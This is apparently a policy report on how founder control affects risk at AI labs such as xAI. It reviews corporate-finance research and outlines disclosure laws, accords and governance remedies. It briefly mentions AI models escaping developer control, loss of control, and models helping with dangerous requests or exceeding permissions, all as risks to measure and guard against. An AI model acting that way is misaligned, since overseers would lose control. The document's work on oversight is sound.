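Faccio, Marchica and Mura (2011), in *Large Shareholder Diversification and Corporate Risk-Taking*, tested this idea on 46,691 European companies between 1999 and 2007. Almost 95% were private, and the largest shareholder controlled about 64% of the votes on average. The researchers counted how many companies each of these shareholders held shares in. They also measured how much each company's profits, as a percentage of its assets, varied over the years compared with other companies in the same industry and country.

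Companies with more diversified owners had more volatile profits. A ninefold increase in the number of companies an owner held, the gap between the lower and upper quarters of the sample, was associated with a 7.8% increase in volatility. In an average company, that would raise the typical deviation in profits from 5.4% of assets to 5.8%. The effect is modest, but of the factors in the study, only company size had a larger one. Companies with diversified owners were also less likely to survive for five years.

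The main weakness of the study by Faccio and colleagues is that they had no data on owners' bonds, property or shares in non-European companies, so some owners who looked dependent on one company may have had plenty of other wealth.

On this evidence, a founder such as Musk, who has most of his fortune in his lab, should be more careful with it than a diversified investor would be, provided that losing money would hurt him. At the price of SpaceX's June 2026 share offering, Musk's stake was worth roughly $700 billion, excluding shares that depend on future targets. If he lost half of that, he would still be one of the richest people in the world, so he may care less about such a loss than a family with one factory would.

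Weak legal protection for other shareholders could also make a controlling owner cautious. An owner who draws private benefits from a company, for example through favourable deals with his other businesses, would lose them if a gamble bankrupted it. In *Corporate Governance and Risk‐Taking* (2008), John, Litov and Yeung compared companies across many countries and in a separate American sample. They found more risk-taking where investors had better protection, and no clear link between risk-taking and the size of the largest owner's stake.

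SpaceX's limits on shareholder lawsuits might therefore make Musk more protective of the company. But this inference is unreliable, because countries with strong investor protection also tend to be richer and have better courts, and either could encourage risk-taking.

Dual-class shares allow a founder to diversify without losing control. In *Large shareholder diversification, corporate risk taking, and the benefits of changing to differential voting rights*, Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka studied companies that introduced unequal voting rights. When insiders then sold large amounts of their stock, the companies spent more on buildings and equipment. Bauguess and colleagues see this as a benefit because a diversified insider's interests are closer to those of ordinary shareholders.

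This view of the wedge is more favourable than the earlier calculation, in which a founder with a small stake bore little of the financial loss from pursuing private aims. Both effects could be real. A founder who sells shares may approve more good projects he once thought too risky, and also more projects that mainly serve his pride. The companies also chose to change their voting rules, perhaps because they already planned to expand.

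### Powerful chief executives

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested the claim that several decision-makers produce less extreme results than one. They took the claim partly from Sah and Stiglitz, whose model of good and bad managers also supports the case against founder control. Their sample was 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They treated a chief executive as powerful if he had founded the company, if he was the only manager on its board, or if he was chairman and either was also president or the company had no president or chief operating officer.

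The researchers had to measure how much companies' results varied separately from how good those results were. They predicted each company's stock performance from the movement of the whole market, and its profits from features such as the company's size and age. They then checked whether these predictions were further off, in either direction, at companies with powerful chief executives.

The prediction errors were indeed larger, and founders made the biggest difference. At an average company in the sample, monthly share returns had a standard deviation of 9.4%. Having a founder as chief executive raised that by 2.1 percentage points, or 22%. Profits and market value relative to assets also varied more under founders.

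Adams and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives did worse on average, and founder-led companies were more profitable than others. The fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers. Investors can reasonably accept this variation because someone with shares in 50 founder-led companies gets the average result, but good results at other labs wouldn't protect the public from a disaster at one.

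Two other results bear on how a board might restrain a founder. Whether the chief executive took part in choosing new directors made no measurable difference to volatility, but share returns were steadier at companies with another manager on the board. As one explanation, Adams and colleagues suggest that chief executives share decisions mainly with senior colleagues, while outside directors know too little about daily operations to have much effect.

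If that is right, xAI's loss of all its co-founders except Musk may matter more than the independence of SpaceX's outside directors, and the error-correction argument is weaker where it relies on outside directors. Such directors might still matter for a rare decision, such as whether to release a dangerous model, that would hardly affect eight years of share returns.

The founder result depends on few companies, since founders ran the company in 9% of the yearly observations, equivalent to about 30 companies. All the companies in the sample were among the 500 largest in 1998, so any that had failed badly before then are missing. This probably makes powerful chief executives look safer than they are, because companies with very variable results are the most likely to fail.

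### Founders' investment and confidence

Founder-led companies also invest more. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) examined 2,327 large American companies from 1992 to 2002. Founders ran 361 of them for at least part of that period. The founder-led companies spent up to 22% more on research and development and up to 38% more on buildings and equipment. An investor who put equal amounts into each founder-led company would have earned about 8.3% a year more than standard benchmarks predict, or 4.4% after allowing for other differences between the companies.

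These results fit the argument of founders' defenders that control lets a founder invest patiently. They are much less informative about caution, because research money could pay for safety tests or for a more dangerous model, and Fahlenbrach could not separate the two. His period also includes the technology boom of the late 1990s, and founders ran a disproportionate number of companies in electronics and computing.

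Confidence is more directly relevant to safety. In *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident Than Professional CEOs?* (2017), Lee, Hwang and Chen compared founders with other chief executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. Founders used fewer negative words on Twitter and in calls with investors, and their earnings forecasts were more likely to be too high. They also held on to stock options in a way that suggested they thought their companies were undervalued.

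The earnings forecasts are the best of these measures because they can be compared with actual earnings. A cheerful tone could just be salesmanship, and a founder may keep his stock options for reasons other than optimism, such as attachment to the company. But being too optimistic about earnings doesn't prove that a founder underestimates danger.

If overconfidence does extend to safety, even a moderate bias could make rare mistakes much more common. In the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to release a dangerous model, an unbiased person deciding alone made the mistake 2.3% of the time. Someone who habitually overestimates safety by half a standard deviation would make it 6.7% of the time, almost three times as often. The size of that bias is invented for illustration.

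### Costs to other shareholders

Research on dual-class companies deals mostly with harm to other shareholders. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Masulis, Wang and Xie compared American companies from the 1990s and early 2000s by how far insiders' voting rights exceeded their cash-flow rights. Where the gap was wider, chief executives received higher pay and made acquisitions that reduced the company's value more often. Spending on buildings and equipment also added less value for shareholders.

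That is evidence for the worry that a founder whose voting power far exceeds his ownership stake will use other people's money for his own purposes. But a founder who already intended to do so had good reason to keep extra votes, so his intentions may explain both the extra votes and the bad acquisitions.

In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class companies. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at first, but the advantage disappeared roughly six to nine years after they went public. Founder control may be most useful while a company is young and still depends on the founder's ideas. This is also a strong argument for the time limits on extra votes that the Council of Institutional Investors wants, although a company's value to shareholders is a poor measure of its safety.

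### Why founder control is not randomly assigned

Founders stay in charge of particular kinds of company, and those companies might have been unusual whoever ran them. An ideal experiment would separate the founder's effect from the company's by giving a random half of AI labs a controlling founder and comparing the two groups later.

Simple comparisons of founder-led companies with others can mislead, partly because founders are more common in some industries. Founders ran the company in about 11% of Fahlenbrach's yearly observations overall, but in 26% of those in electronic equipment, where technology changes quickly and profits would be unpredictable whoever was in charge. Success also affects which founders stay in control, because investors grant generous terms to founders they admire, and founders whose companies do badly are more likely to lose control. The state of the economy may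 also matter. Zheng, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, found that companies were less likely to dismiss powerful chief executives in uncertain times, and argues that boards keep them because they perform better then. A simple comparison could therefore blame those chief executives for the uncertainty that kept them in their jobs.

The main studies of financial risk all adjust to some extent for industry, size and age, but researchers can't adjust for something they haven't measured, such as a founder's appetite for risk. Faccio and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by following the same owners over time. An owner's constant recklessness can't explain why his companies became riskier after he diversified. With this method, the estimated effect of diversification fell from about 8% to about 5%.

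They also looked at inheritances, because heirs don't usually choose when to inherit. They found 84 companies in which control passed within a family and there was enough data from before and after. Heirs had holdings in an average of 3.8 companies, compared with 4.1 for the people they replaced. The volatility of profits fell from 4.1% of assets to 3.5% after the succession, but rose slightly at similar companies without one.

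The fall in volatility is consistent with their theory, but it is much larger than their main estimates imply. For such a small loss of diversification, those estimates imply a fall of about 0.02 percentage points, and the actual fall was about 0.6. The averages may hide large changes at some companies. A simpler explanation is that heirs run companies more cautiously than their predecessors for other reasons, such as inexperience or a wish to preserve what they inherited. If so, the inheritances are better evidence that the person in charge affects risk-taking than that diversification does.

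Another method uses an instrument, a variable that affects whether a founder is chief executive but has no other connection with the company's results. Adams and colleagues used two instruments, whether the founder had died before their study began and how many founders the company had. They used these to predict whether a founder was chief executive, then estimated the effect on results using only the predicted variation.

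Fahlenbrach could not check whether the founders of more than 2,000 companies were alive, so he instead used whether a company was founded before 1940 as an instrument. His second instrument was whether the company had its founder's name when it went public, because a founder is more likely to still run a company named after him. The second instrument is debatable because a founder who names a company after himself may be prouder of it or more worried about his reputation, which could affect how he invests.

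| Comparison | Increase in volatility, simple comparison | Following the same owners over time | Using instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner holds nine times as many companies (Faccio and colleagues) | 8% | 5% | 42–71% |
| Founder is chief executive (Adams and colleagues) | 22% | Not possible, because founders rarely left during the study | 95% |

These estimates all point in the same direction, which gives some reassurance that founders and owners affect risk. Adams and colleagues infer from theirs that simple comparisons understate the effect of founders. But the increases are suspiciously large. Replacing a founder seems unlikely to nearly halve the volatility of a large company's shares. More likely, the instruments are related to volatility in other ways. For example, Faccio and colleagues used the habits of other owners in the same industry and country as an instrument but did not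 adjust for industry or country in that test, so their result may partly reflect differences in risk between industries.

The smaller estimates are more believable. They suggest that having a founder in charge makes a company's results perhaps a fifth more variable, though nobody seems to have measured the effect precisely.

### Pollution, injuries and recalls

Studying harm to outsiders requires different data, so researchers have used official figures on pollution, workplace injuries and product recalls, which exist for many companies regardless of what their owners say about themselves.

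In *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020), Shive and Forster compared greenhouse gas emissions from listed and private American companies between 2007 and 2016. After controlling for industry, location and other differences, they found that independent private companies polluted less than listed ones and were less likely to receive environmental penalties. Private companies backed by investment firms did no better than listed companies. This supports the claim that pressure from investors can make a company less careful.

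But among the listed companies, those with larger boards and more mutual-fund shareholders had lower emissions. Oversight therefore seems to help listed companies, which now include Meta and SpaceX. Neither result proves causation. Mutual funds may prefer cleaner companies, and independent private companies may be cleaner because they make different products from listed companies in the same industry.

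Family control is closer to founder control. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (2010), by Berrone, Cruz and co-authors, compared toxic emissions from 194 listed American companies between 1998 and 2002. Family-controlled companies polluted less than others, especially where their operations were concentrated in one area. Having a family member as chief executive made no difference, nor did having a chief executive who also chaired the board.

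Berrone and his co-authors explain this by what families value besides money, such as their standing in the community and the wish to pass on a respected business. Among companies without a controlling family, those whose chief executives owned more shares had worse environmental records, which doesn't support the idea that ownership alone makes people responsible. The comparison between family-controlled companies and others can't rule out that families tend to keep cleaner businesses and sell dirtier ones.

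Buyouts allow a comparison of companies before and after control becomes concentrated. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw used American government surveys to track injuries at workplaces whose listed parent companies had been bought by private equity firms. Injury rates fell by more than a tenth after the buyouts and stayed lower. The companies whose injury rates fell most were more likely to return to the stock market later, which suggests that the new owners expected safer workplaces to be worth more.

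After a buyout, one owner who can easily monitor managers replaces many shareholders who can't. The buyout also frees managers from the stock market's quarterly pressure. Supporters of founder control can point to that freedom, but nobody can dismiss a controlling founder the way a private equity firm can dismiss a bad chief executive. The firm also plans to sell the company within several years, so it has a financial reason to fix problems that a buyer would notice.

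Studies of recalls suggest that pay and debt, as well as control, affect product safety. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015), Wowak, Mannor and Wowak examined American companies whose products the Food and Drug Administration regulates. Companies were more likely to have product safety problems if they paid their chief executives largely in stock options. An option can rise greatly in value if a gamble succeeds but can't fall below zero if it fails, so it rewards risk-taking. The link was weaker for founders, perhaps because they already cared about the company for reasons other than pay.

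Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam found in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (2017) that companies with more debt, or closer to financial trouble, had more recalls and more serious ones. One explanation is that a company short of cash spends less on quality, and the faults appear later.

A recall can also mean that a company is honest. If two companies sell equally faulty products, the more responsible one will recall them sooner. A company with few recalls may therefore be careful, or it may be good at avoiding attention. AI safety reports have the same problem, since a lab that publishes a bad test result looks worse than one that keeps a similar one private.

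These five studies offer mild support for founder control, because private, family-owned and bought-out companies did better than ordinary listed ones on some measures. But none of them isolates the effect of a living founder who holds extra votes and can't be removed. A paper mill run by the same family in the same town for three generations, for example, is a weak comparison for xAI under Musk.

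### Which findings apply to AI labs

The link between powerful chief executives and variable results probably applies well to AI labs. Adams and colleagues found it almost entirely in industries that other researchers had rated as giving managers wide discretion. Those ratings depend on features such as how much products can differ, how much competition there is and how tightly the law restricts managers. Labs can give their models very different abilities and safeguards, and in most countries they need no permission to release one. But they have to commit enormous sums to data centres years in advance, which limits their discretion somewhat, though less over safety than over spending.

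The debt finding applies to labs that are short of money. A lab that will run out of cash in three months has a reason to release a model before it finishes testing, whether or not its founder controls the company. This pressure is weak at SpaceX, which has plenty of cash, but may be stronger at Thinking Machines, which needs to raise far more than it earns.

The family result is harder to apply to AI labs because a family that pollutes a river may meet the people who drink from it, while a lab's users and victims live all over the world and most will never meet its founder. A founder may still care about his global reputation, but Musk kept promoting Grok's less restricted modes after they drew criticism, so disapproval from some people doesn't necessarily change his decisions.

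The argument that owners with undiversified wealth will be cautious fails for the largest harms, because a company can't pay for them in full. Suppose a lab worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing an accident, and courts would make it pay for as much of the damage as it could afford. Its expected liability is at most $500 million, even if the accident would do far more than $50 billion in damage.

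| Damage if the accident happens | Owners' expected loss | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | None |
| $50 billion | $500 million | None |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion |

The owners have ten times as much financial reason to prevent $50 billion in damage as $5 billion, but no more to prevent $500 billion than $50 billion. A founder whose entire fortune is in the lab would fear bankruptcy more than a diversified investor would, but a $50 billion accident and a $500 billion one would be equally bad for him financially. Any further caution would have to come from concern for other people or for his own safety.

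Companies in the pollution and injury studies also caused harm regularly, so a few years of data were enough to compare them. Catastrophes at AI labs would be much rarer. Suppose each of the five labs with a controlling founder has a 2% chance of causing one each year, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have a 1% chance. Founder control would then double the risk, but there would still be a 55% chance that none of the seven labs caused a catastrophe in the next five years. A catastrophe at one of the five would not prove much either, because five of the seven labs have controlling founders.

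Researchers could learn more from small failures, such as how often models help with dangerous requests or exceed their permissions. They would need the same tests run on every lab's models, to produce an AI equivalent of official emissions data. The labs' own reports aren't consistent enough, because xAI has changed how it scores honesty and different labs choose different tests. With consistent figures, researchers could at least compare a lab before and after its founder dies, retires or sells control, as Faccio and colleagues did with family companies. That study covered 84 successions, but only five labs have controlling founders, so even good data would take many years to give a clear answer.

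## Rules and agreements that can bind a controlling founder

Nobody at SpaceX can overrule Musk, so any firm limit on how he runs xAI has to come from outside the company or from a promise he can't withdraw alone. Two laws require xAI to disclose safety information no matter who sits on its board, though no authority is known to have punished it under either. The other arrangements are voluntary, and xAI has accepted only one of them.

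| Arrangement | Who enforces it | Most that a breach can cost | Position at xAI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force; no known penalty |
| The European Union's AI Act | The European Commission | 3% of annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and recall of the model | In force; no known action |
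| White House accord | Nobody | Bad publicity | Signed |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Nobody | Bad publicity | No known commitment |
| End date for the founder's extra votes | Automatic, under the company's charter | Loss of control | None |

### What California requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and its main duties apply to developers that had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. That total includes the revenue of any company under the same control, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Because Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX, xAI was well over the $500 million threshold even before the merger.

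The revenue test leaves out Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which earn too little. If either trained a large enough model, it would have to publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, but not the results of any safety tests. The law sets no penalty for developers below the revenue limit.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which can all go in a system card. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using models inside the company.

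The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, because a model helped make a weapon, committed a serious crime without supervision or escaped its developer's control. Grok's sexualised images fall outside that definition. The law also gives no official the power to block a release, the power that seems to have worked best at Musk's other companies.

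### Whether xAI's 2026 releases complied

xAI claimed in its December 2025 framework that it complied with SB 53, but it probably missed the law's publication deadline twice in 2026. The Grok 4.20 card came 28 days after the model's reported release to developers, and the Grok 4.5 card came six days after launch.

xAI could reply that the models were too small for the law to apply, and outsiders can't fully check this. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters a model uses at once by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5 and 4.6 as part of a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters. If Grok 4.5 used all of them at once, it would pass the limit after about 11 trillion tokens, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives its text data as more than 10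 trillion. If it used only a tenth of them at once, it would need about 111 trillion tokens. Later training also counts towards the limit, however, and xAI itself calls its models frontier models.

Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 also launched without a model card, but xAI's card bears the launch date. The revision of 17 August shows only that the card existed by then. xAI may have posted the card a few hours after releasing the model, which would explain both accounts.

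There are gaps in the content as well. SpaceXAI mentioned no outside evaluators of catastrophic risk in the Grok 4.5 card, although the law requires a developer to disclose how much they were involved. The law also requires a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment of catastrophic risk in its framework, but xAI left this out of its June 2026 version. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Removing the only two numerical limits looks like a material change, but xAI didn't explain it in the new text, though it may have done so elsewhere.

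As of early December 2026, California is not known to have penalised any lab under SB 53. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, wrote that details of the law were still unsettled, including how specific a framework has to be. From January 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries of incidents and employees' reports with identifying details removed, so readers may not learn whether any involve xAI.

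### The price of a violation

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators had earlier proposed $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. xAI's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.4 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The law doesn't specify whether a late report counts as one violation or as a new one each day. If a court counted each of the 34 days of delay for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 as a violation, the maximum would be $34 million, which is less than five hours of xAI's capital spending at that rate.

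Besides financial penalties, a court case could force xAI to reveal how it decided to release a model, but only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Legislators also dropped a plan for yearly outside audits starting in 2030, described in a July analysis by the California Assembly (2025). An auditor could have checked whether xAI follows its framework without waiting for an employee to complain.

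SB 53 may even encourage vague frameworks, because a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own rules but mostly decides what those rules are. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reports that xAI broke its own policy with Grok Code Fast 1. If xAI did so again, California could now seek a penalty. xAI could avoid one by keeping to its limits or by having none, and in June 2026 it removed both of its numerical limits. Its motive is unknown. California could close this gap by requiring limits that outsiders can measure.

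### Protection for employees

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections may be the most useful part of the law at a founder-controlled lab, because employees can go to the attorney general without asking anyone at the company to overrule the founder.

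SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late amendments that narrowed it, and the California Legislature's analysis confirms that contractors were removed from the bill. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Devin Kim, who says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, left the company before SB 53 took effect.

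Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to show it to that person. SpaceX's directors could learn of a complaint against Musk that he hadn't seen. The directors, whom Musk can replace, would then have to decide whether to act on it.

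### xAI's lawsuits against state laws

xAI is known to have sued over at least three state AI laws, including Minnesota's law on nude images. On 29 December 2025, a day before the date on the framework that promised to follow SB 53, it challenged a separate Californian law, AB 2013. That law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026) explains the two constitutional claims, which are that California is taking xAI's property without paying for it and that it is forcing the company to speak.

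On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, holding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). He complained that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The final outcome is unconfirmed.

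If a court accepted xAI's free-speech claim against AB 2013, California's training data law, it might also strike down parts of SB 53, which requires publication too, though about safety testing. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers AB 2013 modest and thinks the suit matters mainly for the constitutional arguments it previews. xAI's trade-secret claim became harder to believe in July 2026, when the company published a summary of Grok 4.5's training data for European regulators, though California may want more detail.

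According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), xAI also sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026 to block that state's AI Act. These suits show that xAI will spend money to avoid some kinds of disclosure. They are weak evidence about founder control, because companies without a controlling founder also challenge laws.

More states are following California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in New York and Illinois (SB 315) that, like California's, deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so none of the Grok models released in 2026 had to meet it at launch. If a second or third attorney general could act against xAI, enforcement would depend less on California's willingness to apply its own law.

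### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025, xAI announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI code of practice*, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) confirms this and adds that xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

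The Commission's list of signatories also includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which signed the whole code. Meta, DeepSeek, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are not on it. This is a poor record for founder-controlled labs, although some of them may not have had a model on sale in Europe when the code appeared. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

The safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. xAI's June 2026 framework takes its four main risk areas from it: weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI also adopted the chapter's sequence of identifying a risk, analysing it, deciding whether it is acceptable and reducing it. In the same document, xAI promised to release a model only if the risks are acceptable. This was about a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Musk's control had not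 changed, so the approaching deadline is a likelier explanation for the stricter wording.

European rules may also have influenced when xAI published the model card for Grok 4.5, though the timing could be a coincidence. The card is dated 14 July 2026, the same date xAI gave for the model entering the European market. That made the card on time in Europe but six days late in California.

Since August the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to a model and order its recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. If the Commission counted all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $560 million. That is 560 times California's limit for one violation, but only about three days of xAI's recent capital spending. Recall is the more serious threat, because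 xAI would lose the European market.

Critics consider the code too weak. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes a policy specialist at the think tank Pour Demain, who objected that companies can wait until after release to publish reports on their models and need to publish only summaries of their frameworks. The Commission must also be willing to use its powers against a company that the American government has already supported in another European case.

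### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 xAI signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

A board committee normally helps because its members can disagree with the chief executive and keep their seats. At SpaceX, Musk's votes decide every seat, so he could fill a safety committee with people who share his views or replace members who object to a release. The committee might still be useful if it made sure several people read the test results, and its minutes could become evidence in a lawsuit.

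The committee would constrain Musk only if he gave up some power over it. For example, SpaceX could let the other shareholders elect the committee's members and require those members' consent to any release that exceeded a published limit. Musk would also have to make those rules impossible to repeal without the other shareholders' votes.

The auditor has a similar weakness if the company can hire and dismiss it at will. Financial auditors also work for the companies they examine, but American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and regulators can punish auditors who do the job badly. The accord has no such legal backing. xAI is not known to have named an auditor or set up a committee by early December.

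### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a lab and sees its models and test results before release. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators. OpenAI promised to do the same. Musk endorsed the essay that proposed the idea, but xAI is not known to have accepted them by 4 December.

The outside evaluators who tested Grok 4.6 could only tell xAI about the model they received. Embedded evaluators could also notice if the company skipped a test or a manager ignored a bad result.

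A controlling founder could dismiss the evaluators at any time, but their departure would be easy to see, just as anyone can check whether Musk has returned as Tesla's chairman, the post he gave up in his 2018 settlement. This partly solves the commitment problem, because breaking the promise would damage the founder's reputation. The arrangement would be stronger if the evaluators' contract let them publish their findings after a dismissal. Even then, they could only warn people about a dangerous release, and a regulator or a large customer would have to act on the warning.

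### End dates for extra votes

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that a founder's extra votes should end after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend them. In their view, a founder's special skills tend to matter less as a company and its market change. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, which widens the gap between their votes and their stake.

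Few founders would later agree to an end date for their control unless a rule forced them to. If ending Musk's control added $50 billion to SpaceX's value, he would gain $20 billion with 40% of the shares, so he would refuse if control was worth more than that to him. If he had sold down to 9.1%, he would gain only about $4.6 billion and would be even more likely to refuse. The best time to set an end date is before a company goes public, when it still needs investors' money, but SpaceX's investors bought shares without one.

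A time limit on a founder's extra votes would also work slowly. If SpaceX had adopted the seven-year limit that the Council of Institutional Investors recommends, Musk's extra votes would end in 2033, after many more AI model releases. Power would then pass to ordinary shareholders, who have shown little interest in AI safety. So although end dates are a good remedy when a founder wastes other investors' money, they are much less certain to help when a founder endangers the public.

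### Trustees, lenders, customers and insurers

A founder who wanted to bind himself sooner could give an independent trustee a special share that carries only the right to veto a release. The charter would have to bar any change to this right without the trustee's consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has broader powers, since it elects most of the directors. A founder might accept a veto more readily than a trust like that, because he would stay in charge of everything else. The trustee would need technical staff and access to test results, and somebody other than the founder would have to choose the next trustee.

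Lenders and large customers could write similar conditions into their contracts, though most have little commercial reason to. Governments are in the best position to require them, because they buy AI models and are also accountable to the people a model might harm.

An insurer that would have to pay for accidents has an interest in preventing them, and could charge more to insure a poorly tested model. SpaceX has enough cash to go without insurance, but a law could require it to buy some. American law already makes SpaceX buy liability insurance, or prove that it can pay for damage, before it launches a rocket. Insurance would help less with the largest disasters, since no insurer could cover them in full.

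### The cost to a cautious founder

Supporters of founder control object that limits on a reckless founder also weaken a careful one. This is a strong objection to end dates on a founder's control, because shareholders who want revenue could replace a founder who delays a model once that control expires.

This objection is much weaker against a trustee who can block a release but can't order one, because the founder can still choose to wait. The main drawback is that a trustee will sometimes block a safe model. In the earlier example, a founder deciding alone releases a dangerous model 2.3% of the time. If a trustee with equally good judgement must also agree, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, that falls to about 0.4%. If the founder alone would also hold back a safe model 2.3% of the time, adding the trustee's veto raises that to about 4.1%. The veto is worth having if releasing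 a dangerous model does more harm than holding back a safe one, which is very likely for weapons and much less clear for everyday faults.

Disclosure laws may even help a cautious founder. If every lab must finish its tests and publish the results before release, he falls less far behind rivals by taking the time to do so. SB 53 could have this effect among the largest developers if California penalizes those that publish late.
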